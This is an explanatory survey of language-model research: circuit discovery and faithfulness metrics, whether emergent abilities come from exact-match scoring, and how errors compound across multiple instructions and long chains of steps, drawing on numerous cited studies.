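If two circuits for the same task contain different edges, the model might be using two mechanisms, or the search method might have picked different edges from a single mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and must produce the target.

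The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that drew on all four. They found circuits with a standard search method that tests edges one by one and removes each edge if replacing it hardly changes the output. They ran the search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

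Circuits from different bands differed most in the largest model, where their average Jaccard similarity was 0.37. Repeated searches within the same band produced circuits with a similarity of only 0.39, so most of the variation came from the search itself.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one band. The added edges improved results on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, whereas edges that carried out a band-specific computation should have helped mainly on their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

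The result depends on scoring edges separately. A looser method, which the paper describes as common, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Under this method, the edges shared by all conditions seemed to give 51% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model. Keeping only the shared edges gave 12% to 62%. The difference was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Someone who scored by component could conclude that the shared edges were nearly a complete circuit, even though much of the accuracy came from other edges.

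The researchers also checked that their method could find separate mechanisms where they exist. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. They first confirmed in six models that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

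However, the study gives weaker evidence about single inputs. In the four larger models, the two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. These models' circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so their results would match on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. The circuits may therefore share a mechanism without failing on the same inputs.

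Whole circuits also transferred unequally between common and rarer tokens. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens got 92.1% of examples with common tokens right, but circuits found on common tokens got only 71.7% of examples with rarer tokens right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger. The pattern mostly reversed in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

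### One circuit, several mechanisms

Conversely, a single circuit can combine several mechanisms and still have high average faithfulness. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created such cases by mixing two tasks in one dataset. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a faithfulness score where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than replacing everything in the model.

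One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

The circuit could do both tasks because it combined edges from the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both of those circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the boxes circuit. A researcher who saw only the good average scores could mistake this combination for one general mechanism.

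The same thing may happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences or asking about a different box. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested each variant's circuit on the other variant. A circuit failed if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7.

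Of the 136 pairs, 101 came from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. All nine pairs from a sequence-copying task transferred both ways, which fits what Bayat Makou and colleagues found. A one-way failure is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than a two-way failure, because one variant may need everything the other needs and a little more.

Edge similarity predicted these outcomes poorly. The median was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model had a lower similarity than any of these medians, yet they seemed to share a mechanism. The studies used different models and search methods, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but no single similarity threshold would have classified the circuits correctly in both studies.

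Wu and colleagues found separate circuits for different sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs.

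Rai and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by which edges seem to matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, their method put the two variants into mostly separate groups. In four of those seven, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

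### Does the better average belong to the better circuit?

Average faithfulness can also rank two circuits in the wrong order. Geng and colleagues measured the faithfulness of equal-sized circuits by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then checked how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts (or, for the greater-than task, a valid answer). They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with better faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

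Geng and colleagues first took known circuits and damaged them by swapping some of their edges or components for others. Ten of the tasks came from InterpBench, a collection of small models with built-in circuits, so the correct circuit was known. When they set the edges outside the circuit to zero, the damaged circuit scored as more faithful than the correct one in 71.7% of comparisons on one task. In those cases, the damaged circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When they filled the outside edges with values from other prompts instead, the damaged circuit scored higher in 1.1% of comparisons on that task, and it matched the model's answers only slightly less often in those cases.

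They then compared circuits found by four automated methods on tasks in ordinary language models. With values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. A score unrelated to performance would misrank about half, so faithfulness was informative. The mistakes were also usually small, lowering agreement by one or two points on average.

Some misranking is unavoidable because KL divergence compares all the probabilities, while the second measure depends only on the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues identify another cause, the altered inputs that components inside the circuit receive from outside it. These inputs may disrupt one circuit less than another for reasons that have little to do with the original mechanism. Transcoders have a similar problem when earlier replacements change the inputs to later ones.

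To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. Because they tried many sets, the result shows that the altered inputs can reverse a ranking, but not that these inputs explain every mistake.

### What each score can support

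Edge similarity can show whether a search gives stable results or, in a model with a built-in circuit, whether it found the right one, but not whether a circuit is complete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two separate paths that can each produce the answer. A circuit with only one path passes the replacement test, and a search for the smallest faithful circuit will drop the other. Removing the circuit from the model reveals the omission, because the model can still produce the answer through the second path. In the copying study, removing a circuit cut accuracy to below half a percent in every case, so those models had no complete backup.

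Average faithfulness supports the claim that a set of edges is enough for most of a behaviour, on inputs like those tested and with the same kind of replacement. Such a circuit can still leave out a lot. In one of the GPT-2 models examined in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a circuit could reach 85% to 90% faithfulness on indirect object identification with relatively few edges, but needed many more to close the remaining gap. Showing that the circuit represents one mechanism requires other evidence, such as tests on separate variants of the task.

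To explain a particular answer, researchers need to test the circuit on that input, preferably with several replacements and by comparing the answers directly. A claim about 99% of inputs should be tested on an independent sample from the inputs in question.

Sampling is not enough to support a claim about every input, including the worst-case claims that some safety arguments require. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead seeks proofs that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's for every point in a continuous region around chosen inputs. Such a proof rules out rare exceptions inside the region, but only for one fixed set of replacement values. It also doesn't cover a rephrased input that falls outside the region, where the model may rely on a different circuit.

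## Do abilities seem to appear suddenly because answers are scored all or nothing?

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, and it probably explains some well-known examples. It can't explain every jump, because some remain when researchers use scores that give partial credit. It is also unclear how well anyone can predict a jump before it happens.

### Abilities that seemed to switch on

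Language models get better at predicting the next token as they grow and train on more text, and the improvement usually follows a smooth curve called a *scaling law*. Scores on particular tasks can improve much less smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

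Arithmetic was a leading example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and on four- and five-digit numbers until they reached 175 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion scored far better.

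Wei and colleagues already suspected that exact-match scoring was hiding gradual progress on long answers. On six tasks they also measured *loss*, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. Loss fell even among small models that scored near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

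### From smooth loss to a sudden jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a mathematical argument. Suppose that a model's loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly with its number of parameters, N, where c and a are positive constants:

ℓ = (c/N)ᵃ

Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so its chance of getting a token right is

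p = e^(−ℓ)

If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the product formula gives an exact-match score of

p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the token error rate. Exact match behaves differently, as the table shows.

| Token accuracy | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
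| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model with 90% token accuracy would get a 100-token answer entirely right about once in 38,000 tries, so it would almost certainly get none right on a test of 1,000 such questions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore name small test sets as another cause of apparent jumps, along with having too few large models to compare.

The formula also limits how steep these jumps can be. For exact match to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss must fall 22-fold, however long the answer is. Longer answers shift the rise to larger models, but they don't make it steeper on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use for model size. Models have to grow 22-fold if a = 1 and nearly 500-fold if a = 0.5. A rise this gradual looks like a jump only if the tested models are far apart in size.

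### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance, and exact-match accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. However, they had only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so their results can't rule out a jump between those two.

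Next they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that uses 39 main scores. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of these scores, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each score. If most tasks used those two, most of the claimed abilities would appear under them even if scoring had no effect.

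A follow-up test avoids this problem by keeping the tasks and models fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the *Brier score*, the squared error of the probabilities given to the options, and the jumps disappeared. The formula for long answers doesn't apply to these tasks, because the model only has to choose one option. The multiple-choice grade jumps because it goes from 0 to 1 as soon as the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any wrong one.

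Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models. Small networks that read handwritten digits improved gradually with size, but they seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting several digits right at once. This proves that a harsh score can create a jump, but it doesn't prove that harsh scores created the published jumps.

The argument also relies on simplifications. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent and call the assumption of a constant error rate per token "empirically false". If errors cluster in the same answers, exact match is a less misleading score. In the beta-binomial model from earlier, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same answer, raising token accuracy from 90% to 99% lifts exact match on 100 tokens from about 10% to 79%. An ordinary test would therefore detect the ability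 at 90% token accuracy. If errors clustered as much as possible, exact match would equal token accuracy and couldn't create a jump.

### Is the harsh score the one that matters?

Jason Wei, the original paper's lead author, defends the idea of emergence in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He replies that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 does little to show whether the model can add. He agrees that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. He also points out that smoother scores don't remove every jump. On one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a large kink.

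The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a middle position in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require success at several steps in a row, and researchers often can't list those steps before someone has solved the task. So they may be able to predict a larger model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

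Even with the right list of steps, a forecast of token accuracy would have to be very precise. For a 100-token answer, 98% token accuracy gives an exact match rate of 13%, while 99% gives 37%. An error of one point in token accuracy therefore becomes an error of more than 20 points in exact match, which is the score that matters.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as training loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the maths benchmark GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

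Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval. The threshold remained under both measures, although the Brier score had already improved somewhat before it. Scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than suddenly, but extending the flat part of the curve would still have given the wrong forecast.

A continuous score can still be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a model's probabilities become a multiple-choice score. On a science benchmark, the probability of the correct answer among all possible tokens had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) for about 90% of questions. When only the listed options were considered, this share fell to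 about 40%. The Brier score, which is also continuous, did not restore it.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong options, as well as on how much it gives the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% will choose it if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but not if it all goes to one of them.

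Stronger evidence of real jumps comes from predicting a single token, because small improvements can't compound over a long answer. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs per size, each with different random starting values. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

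Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the version saved just after a jump into the version saved just before it. Doing this for 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the jump reflects a change inside the model.

Probability can still exaggerate a sudden drop in loss. If loss falls from 5 to 4, the probability of the correct token rises only from 0.7% to 1.8%, but if it falls from 1 to 0, the probability rises from 37% to 100%. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the loss itself in an artificial task, where a model had to compute 16 output bits that each depended on three input bits. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply, with each drop corresponding to one output bit. Exact match can create jumps, but averaging over many such parts can also hide them, because the average could look smooth even if the model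 learned every part suddenly.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show how jumps in single models can coexist with gradual change across many. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 training runs for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly steadily, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Researchers who train only one model of each size would probably see the jump but not the steady rise.

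To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. This score is continuous, but like exact match, it is bad if any token is bad. The two groups remained. Two groups also appeared when the researchers reset part of a small Qwen model in 80 different ways and retrained it on data that included MMLU questions, even when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

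These experiments used small or partly reset models because hundreds of full training runs would be too expensive at larger scales. If frontier models behave the same way, a forecast for a single model should give the probability that it will have an ability rather than an expected score.

A sudden drop in loss can also have a gradual cause. Barak describes an experiment in which a network's loss and error fell abruptly, although its weights on the relevant inputs had been growing steadily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise notes that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. But researchers can track that mechanism only if they know what to look for.

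### Predicting benchmark scores

Several studies since 2025 have worked on Wei's question of whether smooth scores can predict harsh ones. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared a smooth score, the probability that Pythia models gave to written reference solutions, with how often the models solved 128 GSM8K problems. The models had up to 10,000 attempts per problem so that rare successes would show up.

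The relationship between a model's success and the probability it gives to reference solutions was stable enough to estimate from models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. Predicting success directly from compute required models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. However, the two methods predicted the largest model's success about equally well. Using reference solutions for a model that doesn't exist yet would also require forecasting the probability it will give them.

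Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the intermediate score. They fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C, with constants A and b for each benchmark:

−ln Q = A/Cᵇ

The formula for exact match derived above has the same form, with parameters in place of compute, because −ln(p^L) = L(c/N)ᵃ. This similarity doesn't confirm the derivation, since the curve also fits multiple-choice benchmarks after a correction for guessing. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why the curve fits.

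The formula predicted 12 benchmark scores for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the models used to fit it. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, although it was 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, while two methods that first predicted loss had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted accuracy.

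These forecasts don't show when an ability will first appear. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to results at least five points above chance, and found it reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differed by task. They could predict how a score would keep rising, but the dispute over emergence is mostly about when the rise starts.

Predictions from loss work less well across a wider range of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, was noisy or improved suddenly. Results also depended on the experimental setup. A test of common sense gave irregular results in one study and a clean trend in another, which used a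 different number of answer choices, among other differences.

The disagreement is partly about what researchers hold fixed. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and fitted each data mixture separately. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities when trained on the same mix of data, but that an ability doesn't always improve as loss falls.

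Average loss also treats every token alike, although a few tokens may decide whether an answer is right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with their benchmark rankings. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the tokens of solutions written by stronger models, and combined scores that gave extra weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones or ones the model was uncertain about. This raised the correlation to 0.81 on benchmarks they had not used to choose the weights.

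Similar scores roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute. Scores on parts can therefore help predict success on the whole, but only if they come from text close to the task and emphasise the tokens that matter.

### What a change of score can settle

Rescoring the same outputs can show whether models were already improving while their exact-match scores were flat. If they were improving, the flat scores were poor evidence that larger models would also fail. But rescoring doesn't make the earlier models more useful to someone who needs the complete answer. A model with 90% token accuracy and independent errors almost never produces a correct 100-token answer, so for that person the ability does appear late.

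A smooth curve also doesn't prove that the model's inner workings changed gradually, because it may average over many small jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claim of emergence with continuous scores, different prompts and questions grouped by difficulty, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also recommends comparing results across model sizes and random seeds, which would reveal the two groups of runs that Zhao and colleagues found.

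When a dangerous ability appears matters more than whether the jump counts as emergent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if an ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, tests on earlier versions give limited assurance about the final model. A rising partial score is a useful warning, but a flat one is weaker evidence of safety, because in the Pythia experiments even the probability of a single correct token stayed very low until shortly before the model learned the task.

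## Do errors multiply independently when one response must meet many requirements or take many steps?

Errors are sometimes nearly independent. If a prompt lists a few simple, compatible instructions, a model's chance of following all of them is close to the product of its success rates on each one, as long as those rates were measured on prompts with the same number of instructions. The product can be far too high if the rates come from single-instruction prompts, and far too low if requirements tend to fail together or the system corrects its own mistakes.

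### The argument that long answers must fail

The best-known use of the product comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, he argued that autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, are "doomed". If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability

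(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would be right.

The argument doesn't depend on errors being independent. If each token has at least a probability e of being wrong when all the earlier ones are right, then by the chain rule the chance of a perfect n-token answer is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to show that this conditional error rate is lower than e, or that a wrong token doesn't always ruin the answer.

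The formula can therefore fail in three ways. Errors may be correlated, so that they cluster in some answers and leave more of the others perfect. The accuracy of each element may change inside a larger task, so that an error rate measured on short answers does not apply to long ones. Or the model may correct an earlier error. Correction and this kind of correlation make the formula too pessimistic, but a change in element accuracy can make it too optimistic.

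### Do only a few tokens matter?

One reply is that most tokens hardly affect whether an answer is right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an answer into k *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical operators, and n − k others that the surrounding text largely determines. If a is the error rate on key tokens and b is the much lower rate on the rest, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

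(1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If k grows more slowly than n, and b falls towards zero as the text gets longer, reliability declines much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. If k stops growing, reliability could level off.

This reply is mostly argued rather than measured. Measurements do show that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and that a model's performance on long tasks closely tracks how well it predicts those tokens. But if key tokens always make up 9% of a text, then k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The argument depends on the hypothesis that k grows less than proportionally to n. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, and they describe the predicted curves as "arguments from supporting evidence rather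 than fitted curves".

Errors on the other tokens also add up. If their error rate, b, were 0.01%, a text with 9,100 of them would have no errors on these tokens about 40% of the time. For reliability to level off, b would have to fall at least in proportion to 1/n, unless these errors are harmless. Arbuzov and colleagues think most are, since a clumsy synonym rarely changes what an answer means. That is reasonable, but it changes the standard from every token being right to the answer being acceptable.

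### Ten instructions in one prompt

Instruction following allows a cleaner test, because a program can often check each instruction. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) took 216 writing tasks and added one to ten instructions to each, such as avoiding certain keywords or using bullet points. They chose instructions that one response could satisfy together. They compared several methods of predicting how often a model would follow every instruction in a prompt. The table gives the average error of three of these methods, in percentage points.

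| Prediction | 5 instructions | 10 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Product of success rates from prompts with one instruction | 21 | 34 |
| Product of success rates from prompts with all 5 or 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Beta-binomial model | 5 | 6 |

Models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, so multiplying success rates from single-instruction prompts greatly overestimated how often they would follow every instruction. Multiplying rates from the longer prompts gave nearly correct predictions, with little remaining dependence between errors.

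A small error in percentage points is easier to get when success rates are low, as they tend to be with ten instructions. But the predictions from the longer prompts also had a correlation of 0.994 with the real success rates, so low success rates can't explain the whole fit.

A second test, in which models wrote short programs under up to six style rules, is weaker evidence of independence. When the only rule was a limit on characters per line, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other rules in the prompt, these rates fell to 20% and 2%. Claude therefore could not follow all six rules more than 2% of the time, whether or not its errors were independent, so the product of its success rates on the six rules had to be close to its actual rate of following them all.

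For short lists of instructions, success rates on single instructions can be good enough to estimate how often a model follows the whole list. An earlier Japanese conference paper by the same team, *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (2025), proposed multiplying the individual rates as a rule of thumb. GPT-4o followed all the instructions in sets of three 61.9% of the time. Multiplying the rates from single-instruction prompts gave an estimate of 65.2%, and multiplying each instruction's rate from three-instruction prompts gave 60.9%.

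The team suggests that the errors looked independent because it had removed conflicting instructions and because a model needs to attend to only a few instructions at any point in its response. A licence notice goes at the top of a program, for example, while a rule about variable names matters only when the model names a variable.

Even very accurate models would often miss at least one of several hundred instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* reported in 2025 that the best models reached 68% accuracy when they had to include 500 keywords in a business report. Models have improved greatly since then, according to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). But if errors were independent, a model that included each keyword 99.9% of the time would include all 500 in only about 61% of reports.

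### A good fit can hide two errors

Raising the single-instruction success rate to a power can also give a nearly correct estimate because two errors in it cancel. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added up to five instructions about style, structure and documentation to two sets of programming problems, one of practical tasks and one from programming contests. They describe the resulting fall in success as multiplicative. The table compares the share of problems on which a model followed all five instructions with the fifth power of its success rate on a single instruction.

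| Model | Practical tasks: predicted | Practical tasks: found | Contest problems: predicted | Contest problems: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 55.1% | 46.8% | 30.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 39.1% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| o4-mini | 43.9% | 41.3% | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 44.4% | 30.2% | 9.7% | 11.9% |

The predictions are roughly right, but all seven leading models that Zhong and colleagues compared did worse than predicted on the practical tasks and better than predicted on the contest problems.

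Two opposing effects could produce this pattern. Models may follow each instruction less reliably when there are more of them, which lowers the chance of following all five. Some problems may also make several instructions hard to follow at once, which concentrates failures in those problems and leaves more of the others with none. The published averages don't show how large each effect was, but if the two happened to balance on a benchmark, its errors would look independent.

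### Dozens of checks on a coding agent

Errors are far from independent in *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents obey rules while they work. The rules come from sources such as the user's requests, the project's files and the descriptions of the agent's tools. The 217 tasks average 32.7 yes-or-no checks each. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.64% of checks and passed every check in 28.11% of tasks. If errors were independent across 33 checks, it would have passed every check in about 0.6% of tasks. MiniMax-M2, which had the second-lowest share of perfect tasks, passed 80.34% of checks and got 9.81% of tasks perfect, compared with less than 0.1% under independence.

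The actual number of checks is lower than 33, because Ding and colleagues leave out conditional rules that never came into play in a run. But if every task had the same number of checks, independent errors would produce Claude's 28% only if that number were about eight. Errors therefore very likely cluster to some extent. In the tasks that Claude didn't get entirely right, it failed about a fifth of the checks on average.

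An agent that overlooks one file could break every rule in it, so those errors would share a cause. Some tasks may also be harder than others. Neither problem arises to the same degree with ten unrelated writing instructions, which may be why multiplying the individual accuracies works so much better there.

Ding and colleagues ran the models in several *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to files and tools. Claude Opus 4.5 passed a larger share of checks in Kilo than in Claude Code (89.26% against 84.39%) but got a smaller share of tasks entirely right (20.00% against 28.39%). Its failures in Kilo were spread over a larger share of tasks, although the tasks in each scaffold may also have had different numbers of checks.

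Language models judged all these checks, which makes the exact figures less certain. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to prompts with five instructions, it marked 81.5% of the responses as fully correct, while their checking programs marked only 57.4%. OctoBench averages the results of three judges, whose figures for the share of tasks Claude completed perfectly ranged from 25.86% to 31.26%. Judges that agree could still be making the same mistakes.

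### Questions the model can already answer

Accuracy on each instruction could drop simply because the instructions interfere with each other, as when a limit on line length becomes harder to obey because another rule asks for long comments. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, avoided this interference by combining unrelated questions. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. Because the model might have answered some of these correctly by luck, they measured accuracy on single questions again in fresh runs, so that lucky selections would not count as a later decline.

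When Claude Opus 5 had to answer ten questions at once from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy on each question fell by about seven percentage points. An accumulation of independent errors can't explain this, because it wouldn't lower accuracy on individual questions. The chance of answering all ten correctly could fall much more. If accuracy per question fell from 99% to 92%, and errors were independent, that chance would fall from 90% to 43%.

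The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the model and the questions. When the researchers grouped questions from the whole benchmark in sixes, Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points, while several smaller open models lost more than ten. On two sets of questions that need little reasoning, grouping did not lower accuracy.

Li and colleagues think that models divide their reasoning badly. In the open models, whose reasoning they could measure in detail, the number of reasoning tokens per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions, k:

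tokens per question in a group / tokens for the same question alone ≈ kᵐ

The median m was −0.54, which means a question in a group of ten gets about 29% as much reasoning as it would get alone. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so the models weren't running out of context.

Long and short reasoning shrank by about the same proportion, but questions that normally needed long reasoning lost far more accuracy. The researchers call these questions *fragile*. For any one model, the same questions tended to fail across group sizes (correlation 0.81). Different models mostly had different fragile questions (average correlation 0.24).

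To test the explanation, Li and colleagues put fragile questions into small groups and the others into large ones. Averaged over seven of their eight datasets, this grouping used 43% fewer tokens than asking each question alone, with no loss of accuracy. The result fits their explanation, although they don't know why models shorten their reasoning.

Fragile questions also make it less reliable to estimate a group's accuracy by raising the average accuracy to the power of the number of questions, because one fragile question in a group of ten can determine the result. For groups of that size, multiplying the accuracies of the individual questions would be safer.

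### Does accuracy hold up over a long chain of steps?

In a chain of steps, each result feeds into the next, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the same assumptions as LeCun but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Suppose that each step succeeds with a constant probability p, independently of the others, and that any error ruins the task. The longest task that a model can complete with probability s then has about

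H = ln s / ln p

steps. For a 50% chance of success, a model with 99% accuracy per step could manage about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% could manage about 693. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore make feasible tasks ten times longer.

They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Each model received a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. The researchers counted a later step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

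Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. By the fifteenth turn, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if its accuracy per step were about 95.5% or lower.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong answers, and it kept falling as they added more. Length had less effect on larger models. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they were still less accurate when the history contained errors that appeared to be their own.

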